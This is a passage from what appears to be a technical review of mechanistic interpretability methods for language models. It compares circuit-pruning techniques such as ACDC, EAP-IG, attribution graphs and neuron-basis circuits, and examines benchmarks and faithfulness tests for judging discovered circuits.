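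The whole procedure takes less than 15 seconds and needs no ablation. It had a higher AUC than ACDC, head importance and Subnetwork Probing on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, except on the edges of the Docstring circuit, where ACDC did better. It also found the negative name movers.

This comparison probably understates how well ACDC can do, because O'Neill and Bui averaged each older method's AUC over different measures of the task. ACDC does much worse on IOI with the logit difference than with KL divergence, so averaging lowers its AUC. Their own method scores a head only by differences in its output, so a head can score high even if nothing later in the model uses those differences. The method also still produces a list of heads, since even the version for edges uses pairs of codes to decide which heads to include.

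### Pruning an attribution graph

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build circuits from transcoder features. A transcoder reads an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The transcoder can therefore replace the layer, which lets a researcher trace connections between features without going through the MLP's nonlinearities. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model.

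To study a particular prompt, they fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at the values they have on that prompt, and add error nodes for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges, and the edge from feature s to feature t has the value

activation of s × weight from s to t

The resulting attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so it needs pruning. Ameisen and colleagues first replace each edge with its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, the total influence of every node on every other node is

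B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A covers direct connections, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on. For example, suppose the output receives 3 from feature f and −1 from feature g, and g receives 2 from f and 2 from an error node. After rescaling, f supplies 75 per cent of the output's input and g supplies 25 per cent, while f and the error node each supply half of g's input.

| Node | Direct influence on the output | Influence through g | Total |
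|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0.75 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.875 |
| g | 0.25 | – | 0.25 |
| error node | 0 | 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.125 |

Pruning keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. A completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features that are still in the graph, with removed nodes counted as errors. In one graph of how the 18-layer model completes an acronym, raising the pruning threshold kept more nodes and gave a higher score:

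| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |

These graphs can also show how information changes as it moves through the model, as in another acronym prompt. Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model writes "DAG". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each activate features that promote the word's first letter in the right position. These lead to features that promote "DAG" as a whole. A circuit made of heads could show that information moves from the three words to the end of the prompt, but not that it turns into letters on the way.

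Unlike pruning with ACDC or masks, pruning an attribution graph removes nodes from a diagram of one prompt without running the model again, so the finished graph is a hypothesis that needs testing. Ameisen and colleagues tested theirs by changing features in the real model. One feature's influence on another in the graph predicted the ranking of the real effects fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. The effects of a change in the real model and in its stand-in agreed reasonably well one layer later, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers.

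### What learned features leave out

A learned dictionary never reproduces the model exactly. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model with their largest transcoder and made no corrections, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The original model had got these prompts right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer also usually made a model's predictions worse, to the level of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A circuit of features needs SAEs in several layers, which may make the predictions even worse.

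Error nodes make the arithmetic exact again, but they have no inputs and no interpretation, so a path traced back to one ends there. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written in scrambled spelling, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from.

A transcoder can also get the right output through a different computation from the original model's. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer had a path through seven features in a row, all about Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in layer 1. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model builds up the signal over several layers, the graph is wrong about how the model works.

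Fixing the attention patterns creates a larger gap, since the graph then shows what a head copies but not why it attends there. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" leads the model to predict "Sally", but not that the head attended to "Sally" because it followed "Aunt", which is what makes it an induction head. An attribution graph for IOI would likewise miss the S-inhibition heads' main effect, which is on the name movers' queries. Edge pruning with separate query, key and value inputs does capture these steps, so coarser units can give the better explanation on tasks that depend on where heads attend.

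### Are neurons interpretable after all?

Learned features would be worth these drawbacks if neurons were much harder to use. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with the agreement benchmark of Marks and colleagues. With integrated gradients, circuits of hidden units were still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features. With RelP, the gradient variant described earlier, the two were about the same size. About 200 hidden units were enough to restore nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. RelP also needs only one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. The attention heads were not nodes in these circuits and kept running normally, so the 200 units are not the whole mechanism.

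The connections between neurons are much less sparse. The researchers took the 1,000 highest-scoring hidden units, which have up to half a million possible edges between them on each prompt, and needed about 100,000 of those edges to reach 80 per cent faithfulness. Choosing the nodes first makes neuron-level edges manageable for a computer, but the resulting circuit is still far too large for a person to read.

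They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They picked 23 of the 257 high-scoring neurons, choosing ones with meaningful descriptions, and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". These groups match those earlier work found in Claude 3.5 Haiku with transcoder features. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. The intermediate step from Dallas to Texas is therefore visible without learned features, although they chose the 23 neurons by hand.

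Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did much better than neurons, but they set every neuron activation below a threshold to zero. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that they didn't try the same tracing method with all the neurons left in. Its own direct comparison, however, covers SAEs on four kinds of templated sentence and doesn't include cross-layer transcoders. This comparison is good evidence that SAE features are unnecessary for finding small circuits on simple grammar tasks, but weaker evidence about other tasks and dictionaries.

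In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more broadly that the field had misread its evidence for superposition. He had helped to find one of the standard examples, a circuit in an image model that seemed to hide a car feature among unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks that no later neuron reads that combination, so it can't be a hidden feature. In his view, a neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mixture often began with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. He says the figure depends on how weak an activation is included and on what counts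 as a single job.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote short descriptions of the neurons. With one of these descriptions, another model could tell with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a given passage, compared with random text. Using the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activations undid 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating them. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

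In reply, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token if its loss may rise by the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose with size in the three other families of ordinary models. The Qwen model that Goodfire tested also has an expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left intact. Counting this expert raises the share of neurons kept under their rule from about 8 to 18 per cent.

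These numbers are for predicting text in general, and a circuit for one behaviour can be far smaller. They still matter for pruning, because a larger model has more active neurons for the method to rule out. Neither side's sparsity figures show whether neurons have understandable roles, since a neuron that is rarely active can still respond to unrelated things.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at what neurons write instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the token "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, though these inputs have little in common. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. However, facts were usually spread over many neurons, so a single neuron rarely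 explains a fact.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as practical tools. Neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The disagreement may be partly about different places in the model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons, because the stream needs much more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. This fits the result that circuits are much smaller when built from hidden units than from output coordinates, which are the coordinates of the stream. If this view is right, dictionaries are more useful for vectors in the stream than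 for the neurons that read from it and write to it.

Anthropic's interpretability team developed the cross-layer transcoder graphs. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team has shifted its priority from fully decomposing models to research that can help with safety now or within about 18 months.

Hidden units are now a better starting point than learned features for pruning MLP layers. They require no dictionary, leave no reconstruction error, and give circuits as small as those built from SAE features on the one benchmark that compares the two directly. Anyone who proposes a learned dictionary should have to show that it beats hidden units. But neither hidden units nor transcoder features can replace heads, because a circuit for a task like IOI also has to explain why a head attends to one name rather than the other.

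## How can one tell whether a pruned circuit is right?

Different search methods and different units give different circuits for the same behaviour, so researchers need a way to decide which to believe. Conmy and colleagues judge a method by whether it finds the part of the network that carries out the underlying algorithm and whether it leaves out parts that play no role. Researchers cannot check either directly in an ordinary trained model, because they do not yet know the algorithm, so they rely on indirect tests.

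| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Match with a manual circuit | compares the edges with those of an earlier study | the earlier study may be wrong |
| Match with a known program | runs the method on a model built to follow that program | ordinary models may be harder |
| Faithfulness | ablates everything outside the circuit | the circuit may do the task in its own way |
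| Completeness | ablates the circuit and keeps everything else | the circuit may include useless edges |
| Minimality | counts the edges, or removes each one to see if it is needed | the circuit may lack the model's backups |

The last three tests can conflict, as the OR and AND gates from the ACDC section show. Both inputs to each gate are 1 on the clean prompt, and removing an input sets it to 0.

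| Gate | Circuit | Output of the circuit alone | Output of the rest alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | a | 1 | 1 |
| OR | a and b | 1 | 0 |
| AND | a | 0 | 0 |
| AND | a and b | 1 | 0 |

For the OR gate, the circuit with only *a* is faithful and minimal, but it is incomplete because the gate still works without *a*. The circuit with both inputs is complete but not minimal, since removing either input leaves the output unchanged. No circuit for this gate passes all three tests. A researcher who wants the smallest working mechanism should keep one input, and one who wants to know everything the model could use should keep both.

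Bayat Makou and colleagues call completeness "necessity" and measure how often the model is still right after they ablate the circuit. For 69 of their 75 ACDC circuits, the ablated Pythia model never copied the right token. For the other six, it did so on at most one of 225 test prompts. So no working copy of the mechanism lies wholly outside these circuits. We can learn little about individual edges from this result, because removing a single essential edge is enough to stop the mechanism.

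### Comparing a circuit with a known answer

Circuits found by hand are a weak standard for judging pruned ones. Conmy and colleagues warn that manual circuits probably include edges that do nothing and miss others that matter more. For example, the researchers who found the Docstring circuit tested its eight heads but had no software for editing single connections, so its 37 edges were their best guess.

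Even the size of a manual circuit depends on who counts its edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same manual studies as Conmy and colleagues but counts 963 edges instead of 1,041 for IOI, 235 instead of 262 for Greater-Than and 24 instead of 37 for Docstring. When everything outside its Docstring reference circuit is resampled, the circuit gives the same answer as the full model on only 34 per cent of test prompts. ACDC circuits of the same size average 36 per cent. A method that reproduced this reference exactly would therefore score perfectly on recovery, even though the circuit usually disagrees with the model.

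Testing on models with known circuits, such as those compiled with Tracr, avoids human error. InterpBench (Gupta et al., 2024) is a collection of small semi-synthetic transformers, each with a list of the components that do its task.

The right answer still depends on whether a circuit is defined by its nodes or its edges. InterpBench tests its circuits by keeping whole nodes. When Geng and colleagues converted ten of these circuits to sets of edges, they found that keeping only the listed edges could lose signals that the original test preserved. They therefore kept every outgoing edge of each listed node, which expanded one circuit from 30 edges to 587. A method that returned exactly the 30 listed edges would have found only 5 per cent of the edges in the expanded circuit.

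The known circuit doesn't always get the highest behavioural score either, so choosing the highest-scoring circuit won't reliably find the known mechanism. Geng and colleagues ran EAP-IG on the ten models, each time keeping as many edges as the known circuit has. On nine models, the EAP-IG circuits agreed with the full model more often, on average, than the known circuit did. On one of these, the known circuit agreed on 97.3 per cent of answers and the EAP-IG circuits on 99.8 per cent. On the tenth model, both agreed every time.

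### Does the method find circuits that do not exist?

A search over millions of subgraphs may find one with the right output by luck. To test for this, Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights in copies of their models. In every layer, they shuffled the MLP biases, and they shuffled the query, key and value matrices along the head dimension. This destroys whatever procedure the model had learned but preserves much else, such as the average size of the activations in each layer. They then used each method to search the scrambled model for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's output.

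On the induction task, all the methods reached a much lower KL divergence on the trained model than on the scrambled one. So all of them were detecting something learned in training, even the two older methods that also had some success on the scrambled model. When the researchers searched with each task's own measure instead of KL divergence, scores on the scrambled models hardly changed with the number of edges, as one would hope.

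The check takes little compute and is worth running, but it tests the method, not any particular circuit. A spurious circuit is also far easier to find in a trained network than in a scrambled one. For example, the three-edge IOI sheaf appears to get the right name out of a head that normally works against that name, and it needs trained weights to do so. The induction model also has only 305 edges, so a method that doesn't overfit there might still overfit in a model where it can switch millions of weights on or off.

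A related check compares a circuit with random ones of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that each of their 75 circuits outperformed all 100 of its random counterparts. This is a weak test, because they drew the random edges without requiring them to connect.

### The MIB benchmark

Until 2025, most papers tested methods with their own choice of prompts, ablations and scores. Mueller and colleagues built a benchmark, MIB, to make the results comparable. It pairs every clean prompt with a fixed corrupted one. It also includes a private test set, which researchers can use only by submitting circuits for scoring. The private IOI prompts use names and objects that don't appear in the public ones.

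| Task | Example | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" | GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | "What is the sum of 13 and 25?" | Llama |
| Multiple choice | a box is brown; which of four options is its colour? | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, easy | school science questions with four options | Gemma, Llama |
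| ARC, challenge | harder questions of the same kind | Llama |

Most gaps in the table are there because the model can't do the task. GPT-2 Small, for instance, gets 3 per cent of the science questions right, so there is no behaviour for a circuit to explain. Gemma and Qwen also split numbers into single digits, which rules out one-token arithmetic answers.

MIB defines the faithfulness of a circuit C as

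f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer to the clean prompt and the right answer to the corrupted one, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A value of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 that it matches the full model. Mueller and colleagues plot f against circuit size and take two areas from the curve. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under it, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

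Suppose one method's circuits have a faithfulness of 1 at every size, while another's have 1.5 over half the range and 0.5 over the other half. Both have a CPR of 1, but their CMDs are 0 and 0.5. CPR is useful for finding the components that help with a task, while CMD is better for describing what the model does, including the components that hurt its performance.

Mueller and colleagues also trained another model to do IOI with a known circuit, so for that model they could compute the AUC for finding the right edges. The table shows those scores beside CMDs for the two smallest models. The last two rows come from the competition reported in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*.

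| Method | AUC, known circuit | CMD, IOI, GPT-2 | CMD, IOI, Qwen | CMD, multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Removing each edge in turn | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| EAP, resample ablation | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| EAP-IG, blending embeddings | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
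| Trained edge masks (UGS) | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Combined methods | – | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| EAP-IG with unstable edges removed | – | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

EAP-IG with blended embeddings had the best average in the original paper, but in the first column it is level with information flow routes, a method that relies on vector similarity and never intervenes on the model. EAP with mean ablation has the second-highest AUC but one of the worst CMDs on GPT-2. The columns use different models, so they needn't agree exactly, but they give little reason to assume that the method with the most faithful circuits is also the best at finding the true ones.

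Removing one edge at a time measures each edge's effect exactly, but the method did badly outside GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts, because the method is so slow, and that the effects of removing single edges don't predict the effect of removing many at once.

Three teams entered eight methods in the competition. One team recomputed EAP-IG's scores on many resamples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose scores kept changing sign. It also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help the right answer, and chose the final set by integer programming instead of adding the best edge at each step. This gave some of the lowest CMDs, but it did much worse than ordinary EAP-IG on multiple choice in Llama, with a CMD of 0.45 compared with 0.14.

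The combination of Edge Pruning and attribution patching described earlier had the highest CPRs, including 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2, where EAP-IG had 1.85. By this measure, a CPR of 2.43 means the circuits' logit difference averaged more than twice the full model's across all circuit sizes. The team that combined the methods submitted results only for GPT-2 and Qwen.

The organisers saw no clear winner and didn't compare running times. Most of the serious methods now have a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2 Small, so the field's most popular test case can no longer distinguish between them.

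### How the ablation changes the verdict

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders showed in 2024 that a circuit's faithfulness depends heavily on the details of the ablation. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* scored four IOI circuits in GPT-2 Small on MIB's scale, where 1 matches the full model, and changed only what replaced the removed signals. The last column uses optimal ablation, which inserts constants trained to keep the output as close as possible to the full model's.

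| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 26 heads | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 edges | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |

Edge Pruning's circuits look nearly perfect and the manual circuit looks poor when the ablation uses resampling. If it uses averages instead, the manual circuit is close to the full model, while Edge Pruning's circuits overshoot the full model by almost half. This is probably partly because Edge Pruning trains its masks with resampling. MIB also showed that circuits do better when they are tested with the same kind of ablation that was used to find them.

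The scores are also averages over prompts, so errors can cancel. If the full model has a logit difference of 4 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 9 and −1, the circuit's average matches the model's, but the circuit gives the wrong answer on the second prompt. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024 that the manual IOI circuit fails systematically on some ordinary inputs.

### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

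Whether a circuit is evaluated at the edge level or the source level can matter even more than the ablation. Edge-level evaluation keeps clean signals only on the selected edges, while source-level evaluation keeps them on all of a component's outgoing edges if the circuit includes at least one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that most studies use source-level evaluation or something like it.

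The three-node graph from the first section, where B feeds the output O both directly and through A, shows the difference.

| Selected edges | Edge-level output | Source-level output |
|---|---|---|
| B→O | 2 | 2 |
| B→A and A→O | 6 | 8 |
| B→O and A→O | 2 | 8 |
| all three | 8 | 8 |

The third circuit is missing the edge that feeds A, so A has nothing to triple and the output is 2. Source-level evaluation restores that edge because B's other edge keeps B in the circuit. Three circuits then get a perfect score, including one that misses most of the computation.

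Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the gap between edge-level and source-level results on edges that ACDC had selected in every condition of an experiment with rare and common words. Depending on the Pythia model, these shared edges copied the right token 12 to 62 per cent of the time at edge level and 51 to 99 per cent at source level. The gap was 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest.

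The 85-point figure is for an incomplete set of edges, whose score had a lot of room to rise. Whole ACDC circuits in that model are right 88 per cent of the time at edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. The risk of overrating a circuit is greatest when it has the right components but lacks important connections, which is the kind of fault one would want to catch.

Source-level evaluation is reasonable if the claim is only that certain components suffice, but the circuit's size should then include all the edges that come with them. MIB counts each node as all its outgoing edges, which is probably why methods that select nodes do poorly on it.

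### Can the more faithful circuit be the worse one?

Geng and colleagues tested whether it is safe to choose the most faithful of several circuits of the same size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts, based on KL divergence from the full model. On another 100 prompts, they replaced everything outside the circuit with signals from other prompts and measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. (For Greater-Than, they counted any year above the starting one.) A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the better faithfulness score agrees with the full model less often on the new prompts.

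The circuits came from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and Edge-SP, which trains masks on edges much as Subnetwork Probing does on components. Each method ran 30 times per task and had to return as many units as the reference circuit has. The table covers the IOI, Greater-Than, Docstring and acronym-completion tasks in pretrained language models.

| Method | Misranked, resample | Average loss in agreement, resample | Misranked, mean | Misranked, zero |
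|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

Faithfulness under zero ablation is of little use for choosing among these circuits, because ranking them at random would misrank at most half of the pairs. Using a different score doesn't help much. Across all four methods with resampling, KL divergence misranked 18.0 per cent of pairs, logit difference 16.4 per cent and probability difference 17.6 per cent.

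The losses under resampling are small, though. Geng and colleagues tested each prompt with replacement signals from three other prompts, so one percentage point is three answers out of 300. Some of these reversals are probably chance differences between equally good circuits.

The losses were sometimes much larger in a second experiment, which used no search method. Geng and colleagues made rival circuits by swapping some of a reference circuit's units for others from outside it. With resampling, KL divergence misranked 4 to 8 per cent of pairs on the language-model tasks, and 333 of the 2,879 misranked pairs involved a loss of at least 5 points. With zeros on Greater-Than, it misranked 53 per cent of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 points.

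They attribute this to context distortion. The components in a circuit still run during the test, but some of their inputs come from other prompts, in combinations that never occur in normal use. A circuit may score well because it handles these unusual inputs, even if it is a worse account of what the model does with normal ones.

To test this, they picked 100 misranked pairs where the reversal held on both sets of prompts. They then restored the full model's clean signals on some of the removed connections, in the same places for both circuits, and checked whether KL divergence now ranked the other circuit higher. They allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and confirmed each success on new prompts. Restoring these signals reversed the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5 per cent of the available groups of connections was enough, typically the inputs to a single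 component.

This is good evidence that a faithfulness ranking can depend on a few signals from outside the circuit. It is weaker evidence that distortion explains the misrankings in the first column. There, the faithfulness score and the test of agreement both use resampling, so the context is distorted in the same way for both circuits in both measurements, and something else must contribute to the disagreement.

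One possible reason the two metrics rank circuits differently is that KL divergence depends on all the probabilities, while agreement depends only on the top answer. Suppose the full model gives "John" 0.52 and "Mary" 0.48. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.002, but its top answer is "Mary". A circuit that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0.47, but its top answer is still "John". The first circuit scores better on KL divergence, and it is hard to call that ranking a mistake. It would also help to know how often 50 attempts at restoring signals can overturn an initially correct ranking.

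Using resampling to test agreement limits the whole study. It shows which circuits are better in one artificial context, but does not measure any circuit in an undistorted one. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without recovering its mechanism, and that restored signals may supply information the circuit could not have computed. They offer restoration as a diagnosis and leave open how to isolate a circuit without disturbing it.

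### Does the circuit make the model's mistakes?

A circuit that explains a model should make the same mistakes as the model. As mentioned earlier, Edge Pruning's IOI circuits mostly fail to do this, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* finds the same for nearly every other IOI circuit it tests. It measures how often each circuit gives the model's exact answer, separately for prompts the full model gets right and prompts it gets wrong. GPT-2 Small gets 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts wrong. With mean ablation, the manual circuit agrees with the model on 99.5 per cent of the prompts the model gets right and 15.2 per cent of those it gets wrong. ACDC's circuit reproduces 11.8 per cent of the errors. EAP-IG's reproduces 41.7 per cent, but it has 6,498 edges.

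Since there are only two names to choose from, guessing at random would reproduce half of the model's errors. These circuits reproduce fewer because they reliably pick the right name, even where the model picks the wrong one. A noisier circuit can therefore score better on this measure. With resampling, the manual circuit reproduces 40.6 per cent of the errors, but its agreement with the model on the other prompts drops to 91.2 per cent.

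The rarity of errors during the search only partly explains why circuits reproduce a model's wrong answers less often than its right ones. On the harder science questions, Gemma-2 gets 38 per cent of the search prompts wrong, yet a circuit with 1 per cent of the edges reproduced 80.3 per cent of its right answers and only 54.4 per cent of its wrong ones. Giving errors half the total weight in an ACDC search on IOI raised error agreement from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent, but lowered agreement on the remaining prompts from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent.

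Close calls explain more of the gap between the share of right answers a circuit keeps and the share of errors it reproduces. Models tend to err when two answers score almost the same, and a small disturbance can then change which one the model picks. For Llama on the harder science questions, a circuit with 2 per cent of the edges kept 80.0 per cent of all right answers and reproduced 54.9 per cent of the errors. It kept only 46.7 per cent of the right answers that were as close as the errors, so the gap vanished. On IOI, a gap remained for every circuit after the same correction for closeness.

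The researchers then looked for what the manual IOI circuit lacks. They searched for attention heads to add at particular token positions, and rewarded additions that reproduced more errors without losing right answers. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model gets wrong, the result was:

| Circuit | Agreement on errors | Agreement on right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 14.2% | 99.3% |
| Manual with 63 additions | 75.1% | 98.9% |
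| Manual with random additions of the same kind | 17.3% to 41.3% | – |
| Manual with a constant push towards the wrong name | 20.4% | 98.9% |

The additions reproduce 137 more errors but lose 106 right answers. Overall agreement therefore rises only from 98.6 to 98.7 per cent, and the improvement would not have shown in an average score.

The extended circuit also suggests why the model makes mistakes. Some of the added heads pass on information about the object in the sentence, which changes what the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. When the researchers replaced the information from the object's position with that for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared. So a word like "bone", which has no bearing on who receives it, can push the model towards the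 wrong person, an influence the manual circuit leaves out.

Checking whether a circuit reproduces the model's errors is the most useful of the newer tests, because it shows where to look for what the circuit is missing. However, the detailed analysis covers only one circuit, and the test cannot be used on tasks the model always gets right, such as Greater-Than. As the researchers acknowledge, reproducing errors also does not prove that the circuit has the right mechanism.

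### Checks worth running

Most of these comparisons use percentages from a few hundred prompts, so it is easy to read too much into a difference of a point or two. In 2024, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues developed formal statistical tests for whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite this work, along with work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, to support the conclusion that many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity.

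Taken together, the results above suggest the following routine for a new circuit:

1. Run the search method on a model with a known circuit, and on a scrambled copy of the model under study.
2. Use separate prompts for finding circuits, choosing among them and testing the final one.
3. Test exactly the edges the circuit claims. If whole components stay intact, count all their edges.
4. Plot faithfulness over a range of sizes, including very small ones, with at least two kinds of ablation. If the ranking of circuits changes with the ablation, don't pick a winner on faithfulness alone.
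5. Remove the circuit from the full model and see whether the behaviour survives. If it does, look for backups before calling the circuit complete.
6. Report agreement separately for prompts the model gets right and wrong, with the number of prompts in each group and a margin of error.
7. Use the circuit to predict something about the intact model, and check it there, as Mathwin and colleagues did with the attention patterns in the pronoun circuit. Because such a check ablates nothing, context distortion can't affect it.

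## Does each behaviour have one circuit to find?

More than one circuit may pass all of these checks. But researchers usually speak of "the IOI circuit", as if there were only one, and benchmarks that score methods against a reference circuit are built on the same assumption. Chen, Jin and colleagues call it the functional anisotropy hypothesis, which holds that each task depends on one mechanism, or nearly one, and that a good method should converge on it.

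The assumption that each behaviour has one circuit can fail in three ways. Repeating a search on the same kind of prompt may give a different circuit, though this may only mean that the method is unreliable. Changing the kind of prompt may also give a different circuit for the same task, which could mean that the model handles those prompts differently. Finally, a researcher who deliberately looks for a second circuit may find one.

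### Running the same search again

ACDC is deterministic, but the user has to choose the order in which it tests edges. That order determines which input of an OR gate survives, and Chen, Jin and colleagues found that it also affects the result on IOI in GPT-2 Small. They kept the threshold at 0.00398 and worked from the last layer to the first as usual, but shuffled the heads within each layer, which run in parallel and have no natural order.

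| Ablation | Edges per circuit, average | Edges in every circuit | Edges in at least one circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resample | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| Zero | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |

With resampling, about half of an average circuit's edges turn up whatever the order. With zeros, only about a seventh do.

EAP scores every edge on the intact model, so the order of the edges can't affect its results. But it still selected different edges when only the names in the IOI prompts changed, and larger circuits overlapped less. EAP's circuits did the task poorly, so this variation probably reflects errors in its estimates more than the model itself.

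Edge Pruning's circuits vary with the random seed, and they vary more when the loss rewards only the right answer. With the usual KL loss, the IOI circuits averaged about 499 edges, 226 of which were common to all of them. With the loss that rewards only the right answer, they averaged about 320 edges, with 35 common to all.

### Circuits for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits change when the task stays the same and only the words differ. In their copying task, a Pythia model is given five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and has to produce the target. The rule is the same for rare and common words. They sorted words into four bands, from low to very high frequency in Pythia's training data, with the same mix of word lengths in each. A fifth condition, the control, drew on all four bands in proportion to frequency.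 They ran ACDC on five models, three times per condition with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

The table compares the structure and accuracy of these circuits. Overlap is the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number of edges that appear in either.

| Pythia model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions |
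|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 79.5% | 76.3% | 42% | 39% |
| 160M | 58.9% | 55.7% | 92% | 90% |
| 410M | 44.6% | 43.0% | 96% | 95% |
| 1B | 47.8% | 46.5% | 93% | 90% |
| 1.4B | 38.5% | 36.6% | 88% | 86% |

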